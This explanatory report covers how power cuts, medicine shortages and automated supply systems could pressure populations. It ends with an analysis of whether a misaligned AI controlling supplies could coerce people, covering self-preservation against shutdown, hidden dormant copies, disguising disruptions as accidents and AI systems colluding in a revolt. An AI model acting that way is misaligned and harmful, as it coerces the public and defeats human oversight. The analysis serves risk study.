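A power cut can kill people before anyone goes hungry. Some depend on electric medical equipment or cannot climb the stairs to their homes, and others use generators or candles unsafely. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that about 90 more people than usual died in New York during the 2003 blackout, a rise of 28 per cent. The media linked at least eight deaths to the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

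Without heating, cold kills people within days. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to millions of homes in Texas, some of them for several days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia.

The best evidence on longer outages comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for a 2018 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By the end of 2017, they had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water. From the deaths respondents reported, the team estimated 4,645 excess deaths across the island, with an uncertainty range of 793 to 8,498. The team attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. A later study commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths.

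Food and fuel continued to reach Puerto Rico, though unevenly, so these deaths don't show what would happen in a complete cut-off. But they do suggest that losing power would kill many people long before hunger did. Medicines would run out at different times, and patients who need them daily could die much sooner.

### When governments give in

Shops usually empty long before governments give in. Most of the besieged places compared earlier held out for months or years, but they were at war, and a peacetime government may yield sooner to a smaller demand.

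In September 2000, British hauliers and farmers angry about fuel tax stopped most deliveries of petrol and diesel. Within a week, thousands of petrol stations had closed and supermarkets were warning of food shortages. The prime minister, Tony Blair, refused to make concessions under pressure. The protesters, who had wide public support, ended the blockade on 14 September and gave the government 60 days to act. That November the chancellor, Gordon Brown, froze fuel duty and cut it for cleaner fuels. The government therefore partly gave in on a matter of money, two months after deliveries resumed, and it could present the change as an ordinary budget decision, which made it less humiliating.

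A demand to give up self-government is much harder to meet. During the gas crisis of 2026, China offered Taiwan energy security in return for its sovereignty. Taiwan's deputy economic affairs minister, Ho Chin-tsang, called the proposal "impossible", according to AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026). The refusal did little harm at the time because Taiwan had not run short. But even in a shortage, accepting would mean trusting the government most likely to blockade the island. CSIS reports evidence that China was behind disinformation urging people in Taiwan to stockpile cash, food and water, which could have emptied the shops even if deliveries had continued as normal.

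## Does dependence on daily medicines give a controller more leverage?

Most people can survive on a poor diet for months, but someone with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, can die within days of losing their supply. A controller could therefore put pressure on patients faster by cutting off a treatment like insulin than by restricting food. But only a small part of most populations needs treatment that urgently, so patients and their families would come under pressure long before anyone else did.

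### How soon a missed treatment does harm

The table covers four treatments that people cannot safely stop. The American figures date from the early 2020s and come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from transplant registries. The HIV figure is an estimate for the end of 2024 by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV.

| Treatment | People who depend on it | What happens if it stops |
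|---|---|---|
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | About 2 million in the United States | Dangerous illness within a day or two, then death within days or weeks |
| Dialysis for kidney failure | About 550,000 in the United States | Death usually within one or two weeks |
| Drugs that stop the body rejecting a transplant | Roughly 400,000 in the United States | Rejection within days, weeks or months |
| HIV drugs | 31.6 million worldwide | The virus returns within weeks, but serious illness usually takes months or years |

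About 8 million Americans use insulin, but many of those with type 2 diabetes still produce some of their own and would become ill more slowly without it than people with type 1. The SMART trial, published in 2006, measured the harm from interrupting HIV treatment. Researchers asked about half of 5,472 patients to stop taking their drugs whenever their immune-cell counts were high enough. Over an average of 16 months, these patients died or developed a serious HIV-related infection or cancer at 2.6 times the rate of those who took the drugs continuously.

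Patients usually miss only part of their treatment in a disaster. *Natural Disasters in the Americas, Dialysis Patients, and Implications for Emergency Planning*, a review of earlier research, describes a survey of 357 dialysis patients in lower Manhattan after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. About a quarter missed treatment, typically two sessions, because their unit had closed, they had no transport, or both. Two-thirds had dialysis somewhere other than their usual unit. Many had an early session before the storm. This did not significantly change how many patients missed treatment, but those who had it missed fewer sessions.

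After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, many dialysis patients left the island for treatment. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* found no evidence that deaths rose among people with kidney failure, although thousands more people than usual died across the island. Clinics' emergency planning may explain the difference.

Few patients could leave Gaza, where fighting destroyed dialysis units. The Hamas-run health ministry said in mid-2025 that 41 per cent of the territory's kidney patients had died since October 2023. Some would have died anyway, since at least 15 per cent of American dialysis patients die each year in peacetime. The ministry's figure also does not separate deaths caused by missed treatment from those caused by hunger or injuries. These cases suggest that medical dependence is most dangerous when patients cannot reach another clinic.

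### Where medicines come from

Making a medicine usually involves several companies, often in different countries. One produces the starting materials, another turns them into the active ingredient, and a third makes the tablets or fills the vials. The best figures on where these steps happen cover the American market.

The US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, estimated shares of active ingredient production from the volume of finished drugs sold in 2025. According to USP's *India leads essential API manufacturing, while China gains ground* (2026), India made 29 per cent of the ingredients for essential medicines, while the European Union and the United States made 18 per cent each. China's share of all active ingredients rose from 8 per cent to more than 10 per cent in a year. Because these shares measure volume, making a small amount of a vital drug adds little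 to a country's share.

China matters more one step earlier in the supply chain, where the starting materials for active ingredients are made. USP's *Concentrated origins, widespread risk* reports that China is the only source of starting materials for 12 per cent of the active ingredients approved for American use, and India is the only source for another 5 per cent.

Where the finished medicines sold in the United States are made depends on their form. India made 63 per cent of the tablets and capsules sold there in 2025, and American factories made 21 per cent, according to *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The United States made the largest share of injectable drugs, 47 per cent, followed by the European Union with 20 per cent and India with 16 per cent.

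Distribution is even more concentrated. McKesson, Cencora and Cardinal Health handle more than 90 per cent of American wholesale drug distribution, according to a 2022 study cited in a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo (2026). Pharmacies also need software to approve insurance claims, and many struggled to fill prescriptions when the claims processor Change Healthcare had an outage in 2024.

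No single country could therefore stop most medicines from reaching Americans, but one country, or even one factory, could stop particular drugs.

### Shortages that nobody planned

Drug shortages are already common. American pharmacists counted 227 in the second quarter of 2026, up from 216 at the end of 2025 but well below the record of 323 in early 2024, according to AJMC's *Active US Drug Shortages Rise for Third Straight Quarter* (2026). The USP report that CIDRAP summarises counts only 75 at the end of 2025. It uses the list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which includes a drug only when national supply falls short of demand. The pharmacists also count shortages that force them to change how they prepare or dispense a drug.

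The shortages on the FDA's list had lasted 5.3 years on average. They mostly affect cheap drugs. A generic injectable in shortage cost $20 on average, compared with $169 for one in good supply. A company that earns almost nothing from a drug has little reason to pay for spare capacity. Nearly half of the new shortages in 2026 involve products with only one manufacturer.

Doctors can often work around a shortage. Caffrey (2026), in *Cancer Drug Shortages Persist Into Fourth Year, NCCN Data Show*, reports a survey in which 94 per cent of American cancer centres were short of ifosfamide, a chemotherapy drug. To keep giving patients the intended doses, 61 per cent of centres relied on measures such as wasting less and adjusting schedules. These measures may come under more strain as shortages grow. Jeffries (2026), in *Cancer drug shortages worsen*, reports that disruptions at the drug company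 Pfizer and higher demand worsened cancer drug shortages in the third quarter.

Europe has similar problems. According to PHAGO's *Aktuell täglich 81.000 Medikamentenpackungen von Lieferproblemen betroffen* (2026), a press release from Austria's drug wholesalers, supply problems affected 81,000 packs of medicine a day in October, up from 74,000 in May. The wholesalers have long had trouble restocking about a third of diabetes drugs. They hold 12 million packs, enough to replace the affected ones for nearly five months if they were the right drugs.

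A deliberate shortage is hard to recognise. For 59 per cent of the shortages in 2025, manufacturers told American researchers that the cause was unknown or declined to give one. A controller could pass off a deliberate shortage as one of these for some time, but patients cannot give in to a demand if they think their drug has run out because of a factory fault.

### The flood at North Cove

In 2024, a flood stopped production at a factory that made about 60 per cent of the intravenous (IV) fluids used in the United States. The factory, in North Cove, North Carolina, belongs to the medical company Baxter and made 1.5 million bags a day, according to Reuters. Hospitals use these fluids to treat dehydration, dilute drugs and support patients during surgery. The factory also made solutions for a form of dialysis that many patients do at home.

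Hurricane Helene flooded the site on 27 September and washed away its only bridge. Baxter first limited many hospitals to 40 per cent of their usual orders for the main fluids, then raised the limit to 60 per cent in early October. Hospitals postponed operations that could wait and gave drinks to patients who could swallow.

Other manufacturers could not fill the gap. HealthExec's *Baxter producing IV solutions ahead of schedule at Asheville-area site* describes how Baxter imported fluids from its factories in Canada and overseas, and how the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to raise production. Even so, the FDA listed nine fluids in particularly short supply.

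The table shows the recovery. The November figures come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter releases first batch of 1-liter IV solutions post-hurricane*, the December figures from Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter restarts 8 of 10 manufacturing lines*, and the early 2025 figures from Baxter (2025). The last entry comes from the American Hospital Association's *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage*.

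| Date | Time since the flood | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | 8 weeks | 2 of 10 production lines running, at about 50 per cent of normal capacity |
| 19 December 2024 | 12 weeks | 8 lines running, at about 85 per cent |
| 28 January 2025 | 4 months | All 10 lines running |
| 17 February 2025 | Under 5 months | Output back to normal, but rationing continued |
| 8 August 2025 | Over 10 months | FDA declared the saline shortage over, with some other fluids still short |

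The shortage outlasted the damage partly because Baxter still had to rebuild its stocks after the factory was working normally. Conditions for recovery were about as good as could be expected, since the owner, the government and the hospitals all wanted the factory back. A controller that caused a shortage by damaging a factory could not end it in time for patients who need treatment every day. A controller that withheld drugs from an intact warehouse could make a more believable offer to resume supply.

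### Medicine in the Syrian sieges

Syria's government removed medical supplies from aid convoys for years. The World Health Organization counted nine such incidents in 2015 and estimated that they had deprived more than 100,000 people of supplies (Schlein, 2016, *WHO: Blockaded Syrians Deprived of Medical Supplies*). In February 2018, Syrian officials removed 3,810 medical treatments from convoys heading to Nashabiyah in Eastern Ghouta. The items taken included anaesthetics, syringes and surgical gloves (WHYY, *Syria systematically harasses medical aid convoys*).

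On 5 March 2018, a convoy of 46 trucks reached Douma, also in Eastern Ghouta, with food for thousands of people. A United Nations representative said government officials had blocked 70 per cent of the convoy's medical supplies. NPR's *Aid begins to reach besieged Syrian region but many medical supplies blocked* (2018) reports that the officials rejected all the trauma and surgical kits, and the insulin and dialysis supplies. The World Health Organization kept the rejected supplies for later use, according to WBGO (2018), an American public radio station.

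Surgical kits can return wounded fighters to battle, so removing them is partly denial in Pape's sense. That does not explain the removal of insulin, which would mainly have kept sick civilians alive. The government also did not block insulin consistently. UN News' *Much-needed aid reached some 87,500 people in Syria’s besieged cities, UN reports* describes June 2016 convoys that carried insulin and dialysis materials to besieged areas.

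There is no sign that officials offered to return the insulin in exchange for anything. They removed supplies at checkpoints while the army demanded the surrender of the whole area, and Eastern Ghouta gave in only after a two-month assault. Medical shortages must have made the bombing deadlier, but it is impossible to say whether they sped up the surrender.

### Strong pressure on few people

About 2.5 million Americans have type 1 diabetes or need dialysis, so at most about 2 per cent of households include one of them. In the household calculation used earlier, suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 households someone will die without treatment, a loss of 200 units, while the other 980 lose nothing. Each household loses 8 units by complying, as before.

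A patient's household gains by complying if *q* × 200 > 8, meaning it sees more than a 4 per cent chance that treatment will return. Distrust, which can make hungry people refuse, therefore gives it almost no protection. But averaged over all 1,000 households, the loss is only 4 units each, half what each would lose by complying. A country that counted every household's losses equally would refuse even if it trusted the controller completely. The country as a whole would gain by complying only if people valued each life at more than 400 units.

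These numbers are only illustrative, and they don't account for fear among healthy people, who may have sick relatives or need an operation or antibiotics themselves. A shortage of IV fluids threatens far more people than a shortage of dialysis equipment. In South Africa, roughly one person in ten takes HIV drugs, so cutting the supply would affect families across the country, although most patients would stay well for months.

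A controller that wanted something from particular people would find medicine more useful than food. Neighbours can share bread with someone who has lost a ration card, but only other patients have insulin to share, and they need it themselves. Medical records also show which people need which medicines. In 2008, Physicians for Human Rights–Israel published testimony from patients in Gaza who said Israeli security officers had asked them for information in return for permission to leave for treatment. The security service denied making treatment conditional on giving information. Nobody knows how many patients agreed, because those who did had good reason to hide it.

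Leaders are among the people least exposed to a medicine shortage. Theresa May injected insulin several times a day while she was Britain's prime minister, but officials would presumably have found insulin for her in almost any shortage.

The pressure also doesn't last. Patients cut off from dialysis or insulin die within days or weeks, and after that the controller can no longer offer their families anything. Medicines are easier to bring in than food. An adult using 50 units of insulin a day needs less than 200 millilitres a year, although it has to stay cool. Dialysis is much harder to replace, since one session uses more than 100 litres of purified water as well as electricity.

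### Has a government ever given in over medicine?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a government accepting a major demand mainly because it had run short of medicine. None of the five sanctions successes that Pape accepted involved a medicine shortage. Quiet concessions may have left no record. There have also been few clear tests because countries that impose sanctions usually exempt medicine.

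Sanctions exemptions for medicine do not always work. Human Rights Watch reported in *Maximum Pressure* (2019) that Iranians with cancer and rare diseases had lost access to treatment because banks and companies feared American penalties. Iran's government still refused the terms the United States was trying to impose.

Iraq came closest to conceding. In 1991 it rejected a United Nations offer to let it sell oil for food and medicine, because the UN would have controlled the money. It accepted a similar arrangement in May 1996, after more than five years of sanctions. But food was at least as scarce as medicine, and the economy had collapsed. Saddam Hussein also kept control of the country and gave up only control over the relief money.

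Offers of medicine have also failed to bring about political change. In March 2021, Paraguay said intermediaries had offered it Chinese COVID-19 vaccines if it broke off relations with Taiwan. China denied making such an offer, and Paraguay kept its ties with Taiwan.

In February 2025, President Trump cut off aid to South Africa, citing the country's land seizure law and its genocide case against Israel. American money had paid for about 17 per cent of South Africa's HIV programme, and clinics lost thousands of workers. By the end of the year, South Africa had neither repealed the law nor dropped the case. But it was paying for most of its own HIV drugs, so the cut did not leave most patients without treatment.

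Patients have had more success when they wanted only medicine. South Africa's government resisted providing HIV drugs through public hospitals until 2003, when it agreed to a national programme after years of protests and lawsuits led by the Treatment Action Campaign. Most South Africans did not have HIV, but many of them supported the campaign. The government could also meet the campaign's demand without giving up power.

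## Where do automated systems already decide who gets supplies?

Withholding a medicine from one patient requires a record identifying that patient and a way to act on that record. Software now provides both in many supply systems. It also sets how much electricity each power station generates and how much food each supermarket receives.

A stoppage in one of these systems can interrupt supplies for everyone who depends on it, but refusing supplies to particular people requires a system that checks each person.

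| Decision | What the software does | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Which power stations run | Decides every few minutes | Control-room staff |
| Which districts lose power in a shortage | Mostly carries out plans that people made earlier | Grid and utility staff |
| What a supermarket receives | Usually decides | Shop managers and buyers |
| Whether insurance pays for a prescription in the United States | Decides | Pharmacists in some cases, and the insurer's staff on appeal |
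| Who qualifies for American food stamps | Advises | Caseworkers make the decision |
| Who keeps a ration card in Telangana, India | Officially advises | Local officials, if they give reasons and evidence |

Public reports probably understate how much governments use AI. New York asked its roughly 100 state agencies to report AI that could directly affect the public, and only 13 reported any (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*).

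### Electricity

A grid operator has to keep electricity supply and demand equal from moment to moment. In the big American electricity markets, a program called security-constrained economic dispatch finds the cheapest way to do this without overloading any power line. Suppose a region needs 900 megawatts. A wind farm offers 300 for free, a new gas plant offers 500 at $30 per megawatt-hour, and an old plant offers 400 at $60. The program takes all the power offered by the wind farm and the new plant, and 100 megawatts from the old one. If the line from the new plant can carry only 400 megawatts, the program takes 200 from the old plant instead.

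These programs often run every five minutes, according to *SCED Overview* by PJM, which manages the grid in all or part of 13 American states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's program starts from a computer model that combines meter readings of generation, demand and power flows (PJM, 2022). Staff can also run it whenever they want a new answer. In California, operators can change the demand forecast that the program uses. The system automatically publishes each change and the reason for it, according to *Real-Time Market Activities* (2024), a procedure from the state's grid operator, CAISO.

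Dispatch programs are conventional optimisation software. Machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, is mostly used to make forecasts. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand, describes tools that predict how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. ERCOT listed recommending actions in an emergency, including when to cut customers off, only as a possible future use of language models. It said that engineers hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot explain, and that much of its data was incomplete or hard to access.

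*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to choose which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, and POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that several would help operators run the grid.

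Regulation lags behind utilities' use of AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no US state utility regulator had specifically addressed AI in utilities' operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit in New York cited risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

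Dispatch determines which power stations run, not which homes have electricity. In a serious shortage, control-room staff tell local utilities how much demand to cut, and the utilities choose the districts. During the Texas storm of February 2021, homes that shared a circuit with a hospital often kept their power while others nearby went without for days. When the grid is close to collapse, some equipment cuts off whole districts automatically because people could not react in time. Engineers choose those districts in advance.

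Smart meters also let many utilities disconnect single homes remotely, usually over unpaid bills. In Britain, suppliers could use the meters to switch a household in debt to prepayment, so that its power went off when its credit ran out. In February 2023, the regulator had suppliers stop forcing customers onto prepayment after *The Times* reported that debt collectors had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit meters. It later allowed the practice again under stricter rules.

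### Food orders, prescriptions and food stamps

Private companies run most food ordering and publish little about it. The software typically predicts how much of each product a shop will sell, subtracts what the shop already has and orders the difference from a warehouse. In the late 2010s, software from Blue Yonder was making about 13 million ordering decisions a day for Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, roughly one for each of 26,000 products in each of 491 shops. Staff can correct these decisions, but there are so many that they can realistically review only the unusual ones.

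When an American pharmacist fills a prescription, a computer sends a claim to the company that manages the patient's drug insurance. Software there checks within seconds whether the patient is covered, whether the insurer pays for that drug and whether it is too early for a refill, then approves or rejects the claim under rules that people wrote. The Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, found in 2024 that three of these companies process nearly 80 per cent of prescription claims.

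When a claim is rejected, the pharmacist can still hand over the drug if the patient pays the full price, but many people can't afford to. Pharmacists can override some rejections by entering a code, and patients can appeal to a person. Since January 2025, a California law has required a doctor or another qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

Under a legal settlement over the opioid epidemic, the three largest American drug wholesalers limit how much of certain addictive drugs each pharmacy can order, and they block orders above the limit. As a result, some pharmacies have been unable to fill legitimate prescriptions.

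States can use software to check records and sort applications for food stamps, the main American food aid programme, but federal law requires public employees to decide who qualifies.

### When the systems stop

Cyberattacks have shown what happens when a supply system's software stops working. The table compares three in the United States.

| Outage | Length | Reach | How people kept supplies moving |
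|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | 5 days, then several more to recover | A pipeline that carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast | Staff ran some sections by hand, and lorries brought fuel from elsewhere |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | About 2 weeks for most pharmacy claims, and months for some other services | Pharmacies, hospitals and doctors across the country | Pharmacies used other claims processors, or recorded claims and sent them later |
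| United Natural Foods, June 2025 | About 3 weeks | A wholesaler with more than 30,000 customer locations | Staff processed some orders by hand, and shops bought from other wholesalers |

In each case the company disconnected or shut down its own systems to contain the attack. Colonial's pipeline still worked, the pharmacies had medicines on their shelves, and United Natural Foods had warehouses full of groceries. Supplies could therefore recover much sooner than after the flood at Baxter's factory, where workers had to repair production lines.

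Fear made the fuel shortage worse. More than 10,000 filling stations, including some in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, ran dry as drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The government let lorry drivers work longer hours to move more fuel.

The Change Healthcare attack left many pharmacists unable to find out what patients owed, so some patients paid the full price and others waited. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, said that within about a week more than 90 per cent of the roughly 70,000 pharmacies in the US had changed how they processed claims. Military pharmacies processed prescriptions by hand.

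Some shelves at the grocery chain Whole Foods emptied after a cyberattack on its main supplier, United Natural Foods. The supplier restored its ordering and invoicing systems on 26 June, three weeks after it detected the attack, and estimated that it had lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

Attackers have obtained money this way. Colonial paid about $4.4 million and UnitedHealth paid $22 million. JBS, a meat company whose affected plants produced nearly a quarter of American beef, paid $11 million after an attack in 2021, according to D’Agostino (2022) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But paying did little to restore supplies. The attackers' software for unlocking Colonial's data was so slow that the company relied on its own backups, and JBS said most of its plants were already running when it paid. After UnitedHealth paid, a second group claimed to have the stolen data.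 The companies had little assurance that paying would help, but the attackers demanded only money, and the amounts were small compared with what the stoppages cost.

### Refusing rations by fingerprint

India supplies cheap or free grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people, mostly through local ration shops. Some shop owners and officials have long stolen part of it, so state governments began using Aadhaar, the national identity system, to check who was collecting the grain.

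*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied this change in the eastern state of Jharkhand, in an experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. Working with the state government, the researchers randomly chose which areas would introduce fingerprint checks first. Customers in those areas had to match their fingerprint to an Aadhaar record before the shop could serve them.

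The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft. They made collecting rations slightly more expensive for the average family, and families who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less. In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut the shop's deliveries by that amount. Theft fell sharply, but shops whose owners had already sold the missing grain had less for their customers, and legitimate families also received less.

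Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to rations at some point during the reforms. This estimate is less certain than the experimental results because the state did not introduce the later reforms at random. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that summaries of the study implied it had experimental evidence that fingerprint checks cut theft, when it had none. They are right about the experiment itself, since theft fell only after the state started using the records to reduce deliveries.

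In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl called Santoshi Kumari died in Jharkhand, months after her family lost its ration card because the card was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she starved, but the state government said she died of malaria.

### Refusing rations by algorithm in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana automated the earlier step of deciding who should have a card. Its system, Samagra Vedika, gathers records about each resident from as many as 30 government databases. It uses machine learning to work out which records belong to the same person, since officials often spell names and addresses differently. If it finds a close enough match between a person and a disqualifying record, such as one showing that they own a car, it marks the family as ineligible.

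Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. An automated system confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. When Bee found the car's real owner, officials admitted the mistake but then rejected her on the false ground that her income was too high. Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often sided with it even when families proved it wrong.

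Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. The automated system Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, because the state introduced it only in 2016. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards by visiting people. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute.

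About 492,000 families applied for a check, roughly a quarter of those who had lost their cards. By July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. This approval rate may differ from the system's error rate. Some approved families might have become poorer since they lost their cards, while others who were wrongly excluded may never have applied, or may have been rejected by officials who trusted the same faulty records.

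The state government said the system linked a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Even an error rate that low can do a lot of harm when most families are eligible. If 500 of every 10,000 families were ineligible, and the system flagged 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag 450 ineligible families and 475 eligible ones. More than half of the families who lost their cards would have been entitled to them. These numbers are hypothetical, and the court-ordered checks restored cards to a much smaller share of the families who had lost them.

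Amnesty International (2024) said the reports raised concerns about people's rights to social security and privacy. Its researcher David Nolan told the journalists that a government has to find enough fraud to justify the cost of such a system, which encourages it to flag more people and so exclude more eligible ones.

Automated checks have also gone wrong in Indian states other than Telangana. In Haryana, a government database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and they lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective. More recently, people have lost access to food because of a compulsory electronic identity check for ration cards, and some states have announced mass deletions, according to IDR, an Indian development journal.

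Unlike Venezuela's government, none of these governments offered food in return for obedience, but politicians still decided how strict the systems would be. About 85 per cent of Telangana's families now reportedly receive free rice, and a civic group has complained that the state ignores its own income limits, according to Hyderabad Mail's *Forum flags Telangana free rice distribution*.

### What people still do by hand

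Software controls orders, payments and lists of eligible people much more than it controls the goods. A few driverless lorries have carried freight in Texas since 2025, but people still drive nearly all lorries and load them, repair power lines, hand over medicines and weigh out grain in ration shops. D'Agostino quotes the researcher Asaf Tzachor, who in 2022 counted about 50 cyberattacks on food companies in two years. He thought none had been catastrophic, perhaps because farms had not yet handed much control to machines. Farms have had four years to automate since then.

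Many organisations can also work without their software for a time. Grid operators can telephone power stations, and pharmacists can write down a sale and send the claim later. These methods are slower and need enough staff who know how to use them. When a cyberattack on Blue Yonder in November 2024 disrupted Morrisons' warehouse system for fresh food, the supermarket switched to a backup process, but some shops still ran short.

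Manual methods restored some service within days in the American outages, when both the companies and millions of customers wanted the supply back. A family removed from a list has much less help, because it has to prove the mistake itself while everyone else's food keeps arriving. Bismillah Bee lost her card in 2016 and still had none in January 2024. No officials came to her house, and she told the journalists that a visit might have shown them her family could not afford a car.

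## Would an AI succeed where blockades and sieges have failed?

Hunger alone has rarely made a whole population give in on something it cared about, so an AI that controlled supplies would be attempting what armies and governments have mostly failed to do. The table compares such an AI with a besieging state on the five conditions for useful and lasting obedience. It assumes the AI is more capable than today's and runs much of the electricity, payment and delivery systems, while people still do most of the physical work.

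| Condition | Where an AI might do better | Where it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| It can start and stop the shortage | It could cut off or reconnect many places at once | Food, fuel and drugs need workers before deliveries can restart |
| People know the cause and the demand | It could tell each person exactly what it wanted | An open demand tells everyone whom to fight |
| Complying costs less than holding out | It has no voters to tire of the cruelty, and worldwide control would leave no outside supplier | It may demand something people can never get back, and they can cut off its electricity |
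| People believe supplies will return | It could build up a record of reliable deliveries first | No court or ally could make it keep its word |
| It can check compliance, and compliance lasts | It could watch people one by one | People may stop obeying as soon as the monitoring fails |

### Fewer people to bribe or persuade

The people who ran sieges and ration systems have often undermined them. Soldiers profited from goods passing through the checkpoints around Eastern Ghouta, and Soviet factory managers ignored orders to dismiss absent workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. An AI that disconnected homes through smart meters would need far fewer staff, so the people it cut off would have few people, if any, to bribe or plead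 with.

An AI could also check conduct more closely than past governments could. Venezuelan officials knew who had voted but not for whom. An AI with access to messages, payments and camera footage would have much more information, and its threats could work even if it made mistakes. Suppose it cut off supplies to 90 per cent of the households that disobeyed and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those that obeyed. Obeying would reduce a household's risk of being cut off from 90 to 5 per cent, so the mistakes would ruin many innocent families without removing the reason to obey.

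Close monitoring would still not make people loyal. The Ukrainian districts that suffered most in 1933 turned against Moscow once it could no longer punish them, so an AI would have to keep monitoring people for as long as it wanted them to obey. This might be easier for an AI than for a government, which has to replace its leaders and keep its police loyal.

Public opinion has also limited what besiegers do. Britain let relief ships through to Greece in 1942, and Israel let some aid into Gaza in 2025 after 11 weeks of total blockade and growing international pressure. An AI would have no electorate or allies to make it relent, though it might still depend on the companies that owned and staffed its data centres.

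An AI's largest possible advantage is control of supplies worldwide. West Berlin, Sarajevo and Ukraine all held out with supplies from abroad, which nobody could send if the AI controlled supplies everywhere. But worldwide control would also remove what made surrender bearable in Syria, where people could leave for territory the government did not control. People who surrendered to the AI would have nowhere else to go and would depend permanently on it keeping its promises. A worldwide shortage would also give every government a reason to act against the AI at the same time, unlike a siege of one city.

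### Each side could cut off the other

People could also threaten an AI with deprivation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies", the kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. An AI could keep running in one region with only some of them.

Cutting off electricity would be the fastest way for people to put pressure on an AI. A data centre that loses power has to run on batteries and generators, which can usually last a few days at most, while a healthy adult can live for weeks without food. Stopping the production of chips would take much longer to work, because those already installed would keep running for years.

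Shutting down the grid to stop an AI would also cut off the people who depend on it. Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power and production in the most severe of his three classes of response, for cases where leaders accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A long power cut could kill thousands of people even while food and fuel kept arriving, as in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Disconnecting only the data centres would do far less harm, but people would have to know which ones the AI was using and still control the switches.

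Gruetzemacher also warns that an AI could leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart after people restored the power. People would then struggle to check that the AI had stopped, and the AI would struggle to be sure that they would leave it running once they had food. Each side would have a reason to keep its hold over the other, which could lead to a long standoff rather than a surrender. The AI's position would improve as robots took over more of the work.

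### Promises and suspicion

Whether people would believe an AI that promised to restore supplies probably depends on what it demanded in return, though nobody seems to have studied this. Workers who keep a data centre running in return for food can stop if the food stops, so each side can check every day that the other is keeping its word. The most useful demand for a misaligned AI would be that people give up the ability to switch it off, but they have the least reason to accept that demand, because they would have nothing left to withhold if the AI broke its promise.

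An AI could make its disruptions look like accidents, but people cannot obey a demand they have not heard. They may also suspect the wrong cause. In November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages American air traffic. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation, a software bug and a network capacity problem. People this ready to suspect AI might blame it for shortages it had not caused, making its real threats harder to distinguish from everyday breakdowns.

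### Would other AIs join in?

Worldwide control would probably require many AI systems to act together. In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and much critical infrastructure. They write most computer code and do most of the work of monitoring other AIs, because events move too fast for people to follow.

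In a world with many AI systems, one badly behaved system is usually not a serious problem, since the others would oppose it or alert people. An AI that cut off a city's electricity would face other AIs running the generators, the delivery lorries and the police. Its leverage would weaken, much as sanctions do when a neighbouring country keeps trading.

Christiano worries about all the AI systems failing at once, which he compares to a revolt or a coup. Rebelling is a losing strategy while each AI expects the others to side with people, but a shock such as a war could lead them to expect a rebellion, and joining in would then be the better choice. He thought such conclusions deserved a probability in the tens of per cent rather than "very likely". In 2023 he guessed that people would probably cope if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them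 at once, but AI has become far more capable since then.

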